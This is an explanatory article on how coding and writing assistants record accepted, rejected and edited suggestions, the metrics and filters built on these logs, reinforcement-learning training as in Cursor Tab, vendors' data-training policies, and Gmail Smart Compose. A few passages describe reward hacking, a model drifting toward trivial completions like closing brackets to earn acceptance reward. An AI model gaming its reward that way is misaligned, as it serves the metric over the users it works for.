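# Acceptance, rejection and user edits as feedback in coding and writing assistants

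## What assistants record when a suggestion is accepted, rejected or edited

Coding and writing assistants use large language models to offer text or code for work a person is already doing. For example, an assistant might complete a programmer's half-typed line or draft a reply to an email. A suggestion is anything the assistant offers to insert into the user's file or document. The user can accept it, ignore it, or accept it and then edit it. The editor or mail program can easily record each of these actions without asking the user anything. Companies use these records to judge their products, and some now also train models on them.

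The form of the record depends on the product. Inline completion shows a continuation in grey at the cursor, and the user presses Tab to accept it. In *The Golden Metrics*, a post for the completion tool Codeium, Nick puts the number of suggestions at hundreds per developer per day, compared with five to ten chats. Inline completion therefore produces a very large number of yes-or-no events.

Drafting tools for prose write a whole message or passage on request. Whether the user accepted a draft is less informative here, because a user can accept it and still rewrite half of it. It is more useful to record both the assistant's draft and the user's final version.

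A coding agent is a model that carries out a programming task in many steps, reading files, running commands and changing code. GitHub, the code-hosting company, sells one with its assistant Copilot. When a user assigns it a task, the agent researches the project, plans and edits the code. It can then open a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone may review and merge or close. A single decision to merge or close can cover hundreds of lines, and it may come days after the agent stopped working.

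### One completion, from keystroke to log

Suppose a developer is writing a Python function that returns the mean of a list named `xs`, and she has typed `return` and a space. The assistant can make a suggestion after each keystroke, but it may not always do so. Some products run a small separate model to decide when to make one.

If the assistant goes ahead, it sends the model some context, usually the code before and after the cursor, and the model predicts what belongs in between, a task called fill-in-the-middle. The log can hold much more than code. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) describes 120 items of data that the JetBrains code editor collects at the start of every completion event, including the user's typing speed. It also describes a few hundred more items about the context, the model's run and the completion itself.

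A developer may never see a completion that the model generates, either because she kept typing while the model was working or because a filter in the tool held it back. The log has no acceptance or rejection for these unseen completions. In the JetBrains data, only 31% of generated completions are shown, and users accept 31% of those, so about one in ten generated completions ends up in a file.

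She does see this one, and presses Tab. Many counts stop there, but five minutes later she renames the list, and the line now ends in `sum(data) / len(data)`. A search for the original string finds nothing, while a character count finds 13 of the original 17 characters still in place. Both methods measure persistence, meaning whether, or how much of, an accepted suggestion is still in the file after a set time. The result depends on how long one waits and how one compares the two texts. A common measure for comparing them is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

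### What counts as a rejection

Pressing Tab is a definite act. Rejection mostly isn't, and whoever writes the logging code has to decide what will stand for it.

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source setup that adds logging to Continue, a coding plugin. The plugin reports an acceptance if the user presses Tab, and a rejection if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes some other edit. JetBrains' cancel rate counts only explicit cancellations, where the user presses Escape, clicks the mouse or moves the cursor. Continuing to type doesn't count, because de Moor and colleagues think explicit cancellations are more likely to indicate frustration. But when the same team trains the small models that control when suggestions appear, it labels both ignored and cancelled suggestions as negative examples.

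The same behaviour then gets different labels:

| What the user does | Flag in the RLinf setup | Cancelled, for de Moor and colleagues? | Their label for training control models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses Escape | Rejected | Yes | Negative |
| Clicks elsewhere to check a definition | Rejected after ten seconds | Yes | Negative |
| Keeps typing | Rejected | No | Negative |
| Reads for twelve seconds, then presses Tab | Rejected | No | Positive |

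The last row follows from the ten-second rule as RLinf states it. It is probably the most awkward row, because long or difficult suggestions are the ones that take twelve seconds to read. Typing on is also ambiguous. The suggestion may have been wrong, but the developer may also type faster than she reads, or even type the suggested characters herself. A logged rejection is therefore less informative to developers of assistants than a logged acceptance, and comparing rejection counts across products is of little use until the products record rejections the same way.

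### Acceptance rate and its rivals

The usual metrics differ mainly in what they divide by what.

- Acceptance rate: accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown.
- Cancel rate: explicitly cancelled suggestions divided by suggestions shown. It does not add up to 100% with the acceptance rate, because ignored suggestions fall into neither.
- Accepted characters: the total length of all accepted suggestions, often per user, per day or per opportunity.
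- Ratio of completed code: characters that completion inserted, divided by all characters written. JetBrains treats this as its main measure of completion quality.
- Percentage of code written: the share of characters in newly added code that came from accepted suggestions. Codeium uses this one. It resembles the ratio of completed code, except that a suggestion the user accepts and then deletes drops out of the count.
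- Persistence: the share of accepted suggestions, or of their characters, still in the file after a set time.

Acceptance rate is the figure vendors most often publish, but it can rank two tools in the wrong order for someone who cares about how much code each one writes. Suppose a developer writes 10,000 characters with each of two hypothetical tools. Tool A is cautious and offers short suggestions, while Tool B offers more suggestions and longer ones.

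| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 200 | 600 |
| Suggestions accepted | 80 | 150 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 25% |
| Average length of an accepted suggestion | 20 characters | 30 characters |
| Accepted characters | 1,600 | 4,500 |
| Ratio of completed code | 16% | 45% |
| Accepted characters still there after ten minutes | 1,440 | 2,700 |
| Persistence | 90% | 60% |

Tool A has the higher acceptance rate and the higher persistence. Tool B writes nearly three times as much of the code, and almost twice as much remains after the developer deletes what she doesn't want. That doesn't make B the better tool, because its user also looked at 450 suggestions she didn't accept, compared with 120 for A, and deleted 1,800 accepted characters, compared with 160. None of the metrics measures the time this took, and whether any of them tracks productivity is a separate empirical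 question.

In a live test, De Moor and colleagues gave some JetBrains users a filter that hides suggestions the user seems unlikely to accept, and compared them with users who had no filter. Acceptance rates rose by 46.5% in Java, 32.9% in Python and 47.6% in Kotlin (relative changes, not percentage points), while the ratio of completed code fell by 9.6%, 14.0% and 13.9% respectively. The groups were small, between 62 and 151 users each, and none of the falls is statistically significant on its own. But the ratio fell in all three languages, and the team's offline tests found the same trade-off, so the pattern is more likely real than not.

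Codeium's answer is a single number, characters per opportunity, which Nick breaks down as follows:

characters per opportunity = attempt rate × feedback rate × acceptance rate × tokens per acceptance × characters per token

The attempt rate is the share of opportunities at which the tool tries to suggest something. The feedback rate is the share of those attempts that reach the user's screen. A token is the chunk of a few characters in which a language model reads and writes. The formula shows how acceptance rate can rise for bad reasons. About a third of Codeium's opportunities fall in the middle of a line, where acceptance is lower. Codeium gets 0.30 characters per opportunity there, against 1.78 at the ends of lines. A tool that never made suggestions mid-line would have a higher acceptance rate but write less code. (Nick, writing for a competitor in an undated post, asserts that rival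 tools do this.) When Codeium tried a model with 60% more weights, acceptance rose by several percentage points. But the model was slower, and users so often kept typing before its suggestions appeared that characters per opportunity fell.

Nick also claims that nobody can game the new metric, which goes too far. The metric counts characters at the moment of acceptance, so if a tool offers twenty lines and the user accepts them and then deletes sixteen, all twenty still count. Codeium's own figures give a rough idea of the gap between accepted and kept code. If every human action typed one character, its 1.27 characters per opportunity would mean that the tool wrote 1.27 / 2.27, or 56%, of new code, but Codeium reports a percentage of code written of 44.6%. Nick attributes such differences to users editing and deleting accepted completions, and to blocks of code that arrive by other means,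 such as older non-AI completion menus.

### How a log becomes training data

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make some outputs more probable and others less. Usage logs can guide this adjustment in several ways.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce target texts. When the developer accepts `sum(xs) / len(xs)`, the trainer uses the code around her cursor as the input and the accepted suggestion as the target, and raises the probability of that target. If she edits the suggestion, the edited version can be the target instead. A rejection alone can't be used for this training because it provides no text to reproduce.

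A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one marked as better. Training on pairs raises the probability of the better output relative to the worse one. Inline completion doesn't naturally produce pairs, because the user normally sees one suggestion and accepts or rejects it. When a user edits a draft in a drafting tool, the draft and the edited version form a pair if we assume the edited version is better.

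In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the training system assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. This requires no target text. Suppose an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0, and users accept 30% of suggestions. The average reward is then 0.3, so an accepted suggestion is 0.7 above the average and a rejected one is 0.3 below it. Many methods raise or lower an output's probability by an amount that depends on this difference. RLinf uses a simplified method that omits the extra model normally used to estimate the average. This makes training noisier, and a cap on the size of each update keeps the noise from ruining the model. RLinf also could not use a popular alternative that compares several responses to the same input, because a live user responds to only one.

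The age of the log matters for this last approach because it relies on on-policy data, which is produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. A log from last month records users' reactions to an older model's suggestions, which the current model may no longer make. To avoid this, the RLinf design sends each updated model straight back to users and collects their new reactions.

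If every accepted suggestion earns a reward of 1, a closing bracket earns as much as a correct ten-line function and is far easier to get right. A model that shifted towards suggesting brackets would be reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that does not serve the reward's purpose.

RLinf's published experiment used a language model in place of human users, because the team did not have enough of them. The model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored completions from 0 to 10. Training raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 4.5 to 6.9 on held-out Python examples, above the 6.5 of a 32-billion-weight model in the same family. This shows that the training loop works and that a small model can learn to write completions that one particular judge scores highly. How well this would work with ten-second timeouts and distracted programmers is unknown.

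### Who may train on the logs

Until April 2026, GitHub's documentation stated that individual Copilot subscribers' prompts, suggestions and code snippets were not used to train AI models by default. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) reversed that default. Since April 24, GitHub may train on the inputs, outputs, code snippets and surrounding context of people on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opt out, and its documentation now adds the Max plan. The new terms allow GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, to use this material for AI development, but not to give it to outside model providers for those providers' own training. Opting out stops collection from then on, and anyone who had already refused data collection for product improvement remains opted out.

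The data that GitHub may use under the change includes outputs “accepted or modified by you”, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, navigation patterns and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub does not train on the stored contents of private projects, but it can train on code that Copilot processes while the owner works on the project, unless the owner opts out.

GitHub says that models trained on Microsoft employees' interactions raised acceptance rates in several programming languages, and it cites this as evidence that the data helps, but it gives no figures. The claim is also weaker than it sounds because acceptance rate rose in the JetBrains test while the share of code written appeared to fall.

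JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* (version of July 7, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of data. Behavioural data contains no source code, and JetBrains may use it to train models that control features such as the timing of suggestions, but not models that generate code or text. Detailed code-related data includes edit history and the full text that passes between the editor and the language model. JetBrains may train AI models on this data and keeps it for a year. For individuals with a non-commercial licence, collection is on by default, but they can opt out. Individuals who pay must consent first. In organisations, an administrator must allow collection before JetBrains may ask employees for their consent.

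According to the *Data Use & Privacy Overview* of the code editor Cursor, the company does not train on customer data while Privacy Mode is on. When the mode is off, it may store code, prompts and editor actions and train its models on them. The version dated September 3, 2026, archived by ConductAtlas, has the same wording. Cursor (2026) had announced a few weeks earlier that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The editor Zed stores an AI conversation only if the user chooses to rate a response.

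These defaults affect both whose privacy is at stake and what the training data contains. GitHub excludes its Business and Enterprise plans, and student and teacher accounts are also exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. JetBrains collects by default only from people who use its editors non-commercially. The acceptances and edits most readily available for training therefore come from individuals on personal plans, and probably include few from engineers working on large company codebases under a company licence.

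## Deciding when to show a suggestion

A completion tool that offers something at every keystroke interrupts constantly, and most of what it offers goes unused. Companies and researchers have used acceptance logs in two ways to make such tools show fewer suggestions. Some train a small separate model, called a filter, to predict whether the user will accept a suggestion and block it if acceptance is unlikely. Others train the completion model itself to offer nothing in those cases.

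### Filters that predict acceptance

Thakkar (2022), in *copilot internals*, reverse-engineered GitHub Copilot's editor extension and found that it computes a score before each request for an inline suggestion. The score depends on 11 features, including the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user accepted the previous suggestion. If the score is below 15%, the extension doesn't call the model and the user sees no suggestion.

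The filter appears to be a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A closing parenthesis before the cursor has a weight of −0.999, and an opening one has a weight of 0.932. The difference of 1.931 makes the predicted odds of acceptance about 6.9 times as high after an opening parenthesis. A position that scored 10% after a closing parenthesis would score about 43% after an opening one, and the extension would request a suggestion only in the second case. The filter calculates this probability before the model runs, so it cannot take the suggestion itself into account.

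De Moor and colleagues tested JetBrains models that control when completions are requested and shown. A trigger model decides whether to request a completion, and a filter model, which also uses features of the generated text, can then hide it. In the live test, acceptance rates rose and the ratio of completed code appeared to fall. The filter also reduced explicit cancellations per suggestion by 36.7% in Java, 15.5% in Python and 35.0% in Kotlin, though only the Java result is statistically significant.

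The test of the trigger model was much larger. It had about 3,500 Kotlin users, all of whom kept the filter. Acceptance rate rose by 2.7%, cancel rate fell by 4.5% and the ratio of completed code fell by 2.4%. The fall in completed code is small but statistically significant with this many users, so the larger falls in the filter test are harder to dismiss as noise.

The trigger model blocked around 20% of requests, but the number of generated completions fell by only 13.8%. That would happen if users had about 8% more opportunities for a completion than before (0.862 / 0.80 = 1.08), probably because a developer who gets no suggestion keeps typing, and each keystroke is another opportunity. A test on old logs misses this effect because the logs only record what users did under the old policy.

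In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 66,000 logged suggestions from 113 developers on 12 projects at a large technology company to study which features predict acceptance. The developer's own acceptance ratio over the previous seven days was one of the two strongest predictors. Most features of the immediate situation, such as the suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above it and the time of day, made no meaningful difference.

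The other strong predictor was the editor version, with users accepting more suggestions in older versions. The company confirmed that newer versions tend to come with newer completion models. It attributes the decline to the models being trained on older code and becoming outdated as programming libraries changed. If that's right, the filter is partly detecting an outdated completion model, and updating the model would be better than hiding its suggestions.

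The team's predictor, a small neural network, is correct 97.3% of the time on the last fifth of the log. A program that always predicted rejection would be correct about 90% of the time, because the published figures imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in that test set. The network's results on acceptances are therefore more useful than its overall accuracy. It identifies 86% of acceptances, and 86% of its predictions of acceptance are correct. Without the developer's acceptance ratio as an input, its accuracy drops to about 91%, and without the editor version, to about 90%.

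If a tool relies on past acceptance to decide when to show suggestions, a developer who has rejected most of them during a bad week will get fewer, and so will have fewer chances to raise her acceptance rate. She may want this, but the tool may also keep showing fewer suggestions after her work has changed or the model has improved.

### Rejections that come too fast

Some rejections don't reflect the user's opinion of the suggestion. In *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) call a rejection blind if it comes within 0.3 seconds, before the user could have read anything. They offered a completion plugin to 25 people at their research centre and studied the nine who used it enough. The trial had three consecutive phases.

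| Phase | Suggestions | Acceptance rate | Blind rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 453 of 5,193 rejections (8.7%) |
| Fixed delay, 0.6 to 1.4 seconds | 1,225 | 15.4% | 13 of 1,036 (1.3%) |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 3 of 840 (0.36%) |

In the adaptive phase the plugin waited between 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. It waited longer when the developer seemed to be debugging, and less when she had accepted more suggestions in the last minute.

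Blind rejections explain little of the improvement. Removing all 453 of them from the first phase raises its acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. A likelier cause is that, without a delay, every keystroke produced a new suggestion, so a developer could reject several versions of the same line before pausing and accepting one. If so, much of the gain came from showing fewer repeated suggestions for the same line.

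The gain from adding a delay is large enough to take seriously even with nine people. The further gain from adapting the delay is not, because its p-value is 0.045, the test treats suggestions as independent although they all came from the same few developers, and the phases were not randomised.

*Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025), by the same team, tests a filter that blocks some suggestion requests, again with nine active users. The filter's inputs include typing speed, pauses and recent acceptances, but no code. Before the filter was added, developers accepted 427 of 2,319 suggestions (18.4%). Afterwards, the filter blocked 768 of 2,190 requests, and developers accepted 486 of the remaining 1,422 (34.2%).

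The filter probably doesn't account for the whole increase in the acceptance rate. At the old rate, 2,190 requests would have produced about 403 acceptances. A filter that blocked only unwanted suggestions would have kept those 403 and raised the acceptance rate to 28.4%. That leaves 83 acceptances unexplained. Some may have come from requests that the filter delayed until a better moment, but the developers may also have been more used to the plugin by then or working on easier tasks. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations.

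### Training the model to stay silent

Cursor took the second approach with Tab, which predicts a user's next edit and can jump to other places in the code. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) describes the method, which uses reinforcement learning (RL). The team considered a separate filter like Copilot's, which they guess GitHub trained to predict acceptance. They changed the Tab model instead because it already represents the code in much more detail than the 11 features in Copilot's filter can.

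Suppose the model should make a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jain's example gives an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive when p is above 25% and negative when it is below, so a model that maximises its reward makes the suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training system never has to estimate p.

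The same construction works for any threshold t. If an accepted suggestion earns 1 − t and a rejected one earns −t, the expected reward is p − t. The scale of the rewards doesn't matter. With a reward of A for acceptance and a penalty of B for rejection, the threshold is B / (A + B), so rewards of 3 and −1 also give 25%. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion is worth, which is three at a threshold of 25%, nine at 10% and one at 50%.

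Jain describes the result as a policy that targets a particular acceptance rate, which is slightly misleading because the 25% is a minimum for each suggestion, so the average across suggestions will be higher.

These rewards also leave the model with an incentive to suggest brackets instead of functions. A closing bracket that users accept 95% of the time has an average reward of 0.70, while a ten-line function that they accept 40% of the time has an average reward of 0.15. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and takes the suggestion's size into account. If the reward for an accepted function were tripled to 2.25 and the reward for a rejected one stayed at -0.25, the function's average reward would be 0.75, slightly more than the bracket's. The minimum probability of acceptance for suggesting such a function would drop to 10%.

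To raise the average reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, and here the policy is the Tab model. Write s for the situation (the code and the cursor), a for the action (a particular suggestion, or silence), θ for the model's weights, π(a | s, θ) for the probability that the model takes action a, and R(s, a) for the reward. If J(θ) is the average reward, then the direction in which to change the weights is:

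∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

∇ is the gradient, the change in weights that increases a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the situations that arise and the actions the model takes in them. For each logged action, the system computes the change in the weights that would make that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction, and a rejected one moves them in the opposite direction, by a third as much in Jain's example.

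The formula averages over the current model's actions, so the method needs on-policy data. Suppose the old model made suggestion X half the time in some situation, and an update reduces this to one time in ten. X still appears in half of the old log's rows for that situation, so an average over those rows gives X too much weight. A trainer can reweight the old rows to compensate, but the estimates become noisier as the two models diverge, and reweighting cannot account for suggestions the old model never made.

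Cursor therefore sends each new version, or checkpoint, to users before the next step, as in RLinf's design. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so an average round covers 25 to 33 million of them. Few tools have enough traffic to learn much in two hours. Users also work with every intermediate version, including any that turn out worse.

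This method's advantage over a filter is that it uses everything the model represents about the code, but the Tab model has to run on every user action, even when it shows nothing. JetBrains' trigger model avoids some of those runs.

### What a quieter model gains

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes on the same traffic, the number of accepted suggestions rises by about 1%, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01.

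The benefit is that users see fewer suggestions they don't want. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them (a made-up rate, since Cursor gives no absolute figure), so they accepted 300 and passed over 700. The new model makes 790 suggestions at an acceptance rate of 38.4%, so users accept about 303 and pass over 487. They accept about as many suggestions as before and pass over about 30% fewer.

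The new model probably also improved some of the suggestions it still showed. If it had only filtered out 21% of suggestions, and never removed one that a user would have accepted, the acceptance rate would have risen by 26.6% (1 / 0.79 = 1.266). Cursor reports a slightly larger increase, and a real filter would remove some suggestions that users would have accepted. But the post doesn't report how long the suggestions were or how many stayed in the file, so a shift towards shorter and safer suggestions could produce the same numbers.

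GitHub published comparable figures in 2025 for Copilot's next edit suggestions model, which proposes changes to existing code as well as additions at the cursor. Each figure comes from a live test against the model then in use. The last column below multiplies the two changes, assuming that both groups had the same number of opportunities.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied accepted suggestions |
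|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The April release looks like a better model by any of these measures, while the May and November releases seem mostly to make fewer suggestions. GitHub says it made this change in May because developers had complained of too many suggestions. The November release has the largest rise in acceptance rate of GitHub's three, but it is the only release in the table where users probably accepted fewer suggestions in total. It was also faster, which may have been worth the loss. Ranking GitHub's three releases by acceptance rate gives the reverse of their order by accepted suggestions.

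Users also disagree about how readily a tool should make suggestions. GitHub reports that some developers found the model too eager, while others wanted it to jump in immediately and continuously. In terms of Cursor's reward, the two groups differ on how many unwanted suggestions a useful one is worth, so no single threshold can suit both. GitHub is exploring a version that adapts to each developer's pattern of accepting, dismissing and ignoring suggestions. Cognition, in *Windsurf Tab v2*, claims 25–75% more accepted code for the Windsurf editor with a feature it calls "Variable Aggression". That figure measures the amount of accepted code, which a company can't increase just by showing fewer suggestions.

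### Suggestions that never get a label

The log records reactions only to suggestions that the tool rated promising enough to show, so a new filter trained on it can't learn which suggestions the old one was wrong to hold back. Suppose a filter blocks nearly everything in a new programming language because early suggestions were poor. If the completion model later improves in that language, the log will contain almost no acceptances that reflect the improvement. The company also can't tell from the log how many of the hidden suggestions users would have wanted.

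To collect unbiased training data for new control models at JetBrains, De Moor and colleagues must switch off the existing ones. This makes completion noticeably worse for the users involved, so the team collects much less data for the filter model. They suspect this shortage of data is why, at some settings in PHP, it was better to rely on the trigger model, even though the filter model has more information.

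Cursor's method has the same gap. When the Tab model shows nothing, the reward is 0 whatever the user would have done. That makes the whole term in the formula above zero, so showing nothing has no direct effect on the weights. It becomes more likely only because training makes rejected suggestions less likely. Because the model chooses its actions partly at random, it will still sometimes make a suggestion it usually withholds. But if the chance of a suggestion in some type of situation falls from 50% to 1%, the number of labels from that type of situation falls fifty-fold.

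The direct remedy is to show a random sample of the suggestions the tool would normally hold back. Suppose a tool holds back 10 million suggestions a day, and users would accept 5% of them. Showing a random 1% of the hidden suggestions adds 100,000 a day, of which users accept 5,000 and pass over 95,000. With a threshold of 25%, each extra suggestion has an expected reward of 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20. In return, the company learns the acceptance rate of its hidden suggestions to within about 0.14 percentage points, and can count each sampled label 100 times in training to represent the labels it didn't collect.

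This seems a small burden for a company with that much traffic, at least if its filter treats all users alike. It is much harder for a small tool or a personal filter. The nine-person trial blocked 768 requests. Showing suggestions for 1% of them would have produced about eight labels. Showing 10% would have produced 77, with perhaps four acceptances if users would have accepted 5%. A filter for a single developer would have even less data to learn from, and she would get all the extra interruptions from the experiment.

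An easier but partial remedy is to learn from users' requests for suggestions. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) trained a trigger model for a plugin that let developers request a completion with a keyboard shortcut. They counted every shortcut request as a positive example, even if the developer rejected the result, because they assumed the developer had wanted a suggestion at that moment. They tried their models with 34 developers over 74,000 requests. This method provides labels for some moments when the tool showed nothing, but only from developers who know the shortcut and use it. It misses moments when developers would have welcomed a suggestion but didn't think to ask.

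GitHub avoids the problem in training by not using acceptances as the reward. Instead, a large language model grades next edit suggestions against written criteria, and it can grade suggestions that no user has seen. GitHub also trains the suggestion model on examples in which the right action is to make no edit. It first trained on pull requests, which contain almost no such examples and don't record the order in which developers make changes. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an ordinary language model, so GitHub switched to recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers.

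Acceptance still affects which model users get. GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month and runs live tests on the most promising, tracking acceptance, how often users hide suggestions, and speed. Choosing among many candidates by acceptance rate also favours models that suggest less, though the effect builds more slowly than when a model is trained on acceptances every two hours. The grader's scores are limited by its written criteria, which GitHub has to keep revising as it finds new kinds of unhelpful edit.

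## Acceptance signals in email and document autocomplete

Google's Smart Compose was completing sentences in Gmail by 2019. It suggests a continuation as the user types an email, and the user presses Tab to accept it. It works much like code completion, but an acceptance is weaker evidence in prose than in code, and even a correct suggestion can slow down a fast typist.

### How Smart Compose chose a phrase

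*Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes a language model that Google trained on text drawn from about 8 billion English emails written by its users. The model was trained to predict the text of the emails, not users' reactions to suggestions. Its input includes the words typed so far, the subject line, the previous message if the email is a reply, the date and time, and the user's locale. It can therefore offer "Good morning" early in the day and spell "behaviour" the British way for a British user.

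The system builds a phrase by beam search. It takes the most likely next words, extends each with its most likely successors, keeps the best few sequences and repeats. A sequence is complete when it reaches the end of the sentence or a maximum length. A response feels instantaneous up to about 100 milliseconds (ms), and Google wanted 90% of requests to finish within 60 ms.

Only the best sequence can appear, and only if its confidence score passes a threshold. The score is the logarithm of the phrase's probability, adjusted for length because each extra word lowers that probability and long phrases would otherwise rarely qualify. Suppose the adjusted score is the average log probability per word. A two-word phrase whose words have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 then scores the same as if each word had a probability of about 0.73. A five-word phrase with a probability of 0.75 for each word scores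 slightly higher, although the chance that all its words are right is only 24%, compared with 54% for the shorter phrase.

Google set the threshold so that suggestions appear at a target frequency. Cursor's reward instead fixes how likely an acceptance must be for a suggestion to be worth making. With a frequency target, a better model makes the same number of suggestions but gets more of them right.

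A single model for everyone misses names and habits of phrasing, so Google added a small personal model for each user. It counts which words tend to follow which in the user's sent mail from the past few months. That mail includes any suggestions the user accepted and sent. At each step of the beam search, the system mixes the two models' probabilities:

P(final) = α × P(personal) + (1 − α) × P(global)

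In one test account, a user had typed "Will this work for sm". The global model suggested "small group?", while the mixture of the global and personal models suggested "smartcompose?". The mixture's suggestion depends on α, the weight given to the personal model. Suppose the personal model gives "smartcompose" a probability of 0.5 and "small" 0.02, while the global model gives them 0 and 0.3. With α at 0.4, "smartcompose" gets 0.20 and "small" gets 0.188. With α at 0.3, "smartcompose" gets 0.15 and "small" gets 0.216. Google tried 11 values of α and found that 0.4 worked best.

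### Offline and live measures

The team measured suggestion quality offline mainly with ExactMatch, the share of suggested phrases that match word for word what came next in a stored email. The team adjusted each model's threshold so that all models made suggestions equally often. Otherwise, a model with a higher threshold would have scored better just by making fewer suggestions.

| Length of suggestion | Recurrent network | Large Transformer |
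|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 84.6% | 85.3% |
| 2 words | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 3 words | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| 5 words | 31.8% | 43.9% |
| All lengths | 67.0% | 67.7% |

The Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, was much better at long phrases than the older recurrent network, but it took about four times as long per suggestion. Because most suggestions are short, the two designs' overall scores are nearly equal, and Google judged the faster recurrent network more suitable for Gmail. But the overall score counts a single matched word as much as a matched five-word phrase, so it understates how much more typing the Transformer could save.

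The live measure was click-through rate, presumably the share of displayed suggestions that users accepted. After Google launched the personal models, click-through rate rose by around 6% and ExactMatch by 10%, relative to their previous values. Click-through may have risen less because users had already been accepting generic phrases close to their own wording. Replacing such a phrase with the user's exact words improves ExactMatch but adds no acceptance.

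Google also reported that Smart Compose saved users over one billion characters of typing a week. Gmail had more than 1.5 billion users, so the average was less than one character per user per week, although many of those users probably wrote little or used languages the tool didn't support. The reported figure also doesn't account for the time people spent reading suggestions.

### What an accepted phrase means

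If a developer accepts a call to a function that doesn't exist, the compiler or a test will usually produce an error, and she will remove the line. Emails have no such check, so a sentence that is slightly too cold, or that promises something the sender didn't mean to, stays in the text unless the sender notices it.

Prose also has many equally good wordings. If the model suggests "Thanks for your help" and the stored email has "Thank you for helping", ExactMatch counts the suggestion as a failure, although the writer might gladly have accepted it. Acceptance can instead overrate a suggestion, because a writer who wants to finish may accept an adequate phrase she would never have written. If one model suggests her own wording and another suggests something blander but passable, she may accept both, and a reward based on acceptance would then score the two models equally.

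In *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition*, Arnold, Gajos and Kalai (2016) found that people treated single words as predictions of what they were about to type, but phrases as suggestions about what to say. Phrases also affected the content of their writing more. Accepting "conference" after typing "conf" is good evidence that the user meant that word, but accepting a whole phrase is weaker evidence that she already had it in mind.

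Acceptance can also hide a fault that shows up only across many users. Chen and colleagues found that the model suggested "Did you want to meet him" after a sentence about meeting an investor, but "her" after one about a nurse. Many users would accept either suggestion because the pronoun happened to be correct, and the log would record each acceptance as a success. Google found the pattern by testing the model and then blocked every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun.

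### When accepting is slower than typing

Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, start from rough estimates of how long a suggestion takes to read: 60 ms for moving the eyes and 40 ms for each character. Suppose a user who types 60 words a minute, or one character every 200 ms, has typed "Looking" and a space, and the tool suggests "forward to seeing you". Reading this 21-character suggestion takes 0.9 seconds.

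| What she does | Key presses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Types "forward to seeing you" with no suggestion on screen | 21 | 4.2 s |
| Reads the suggestion and presses Tab | 1 | 1.1 s |
| Types "forward to our call" with no suggestion on screen | 19 | 3.8 s |
| Reads and accepts the suggestion, deletes "seeing you", types "our call" | 19 | 4.7 s |
| Reads and ignores the suggestion, types "forward to our call" | 19 | 4.7 s |

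If the writer wants the suggested phrase as it stands, accepting it saves her about three seconds. If she wants "our call" instead, she loses 0.9 seconds whether she accepts the suggestion and corrects it or ignores it, but the log shows an acceptance in the first case and a rejection in the second.

Accepting the full phrase saves the typist 20 key presses, or 4 seconds, and reading it takes 0.9 seconds. If she keeps typing whenever the phrase is wrong, showing it saves time on average only if it is right more than 22.5% of the time. For someone who types twice as fast, the threshold is 45%. The threshold is also 45% for the first typist if the suggestion is only the word "you", because a short suggestion saves little typing and she still has to look at it.

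These figures leave out the time she needs to decide whether the suggestion matches what she wants to say. In a pilot reported in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021), 30 people wrote emails with a list of suggested phrases, initially four phrases of up to four words. Selecting one took 4.3 seconds on average. At that pace, accepting "forward to seeing you" is slightly slower for her than typing it, even when it is exactly right. Someone who types 40 words a minute would need 6.3 seconds to type it, so accepting would still save time. Selection times varied widely (the standard deviation was 4.5 seconds), so some selections must have been much quicker than the average.

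### Experiments on reading cost

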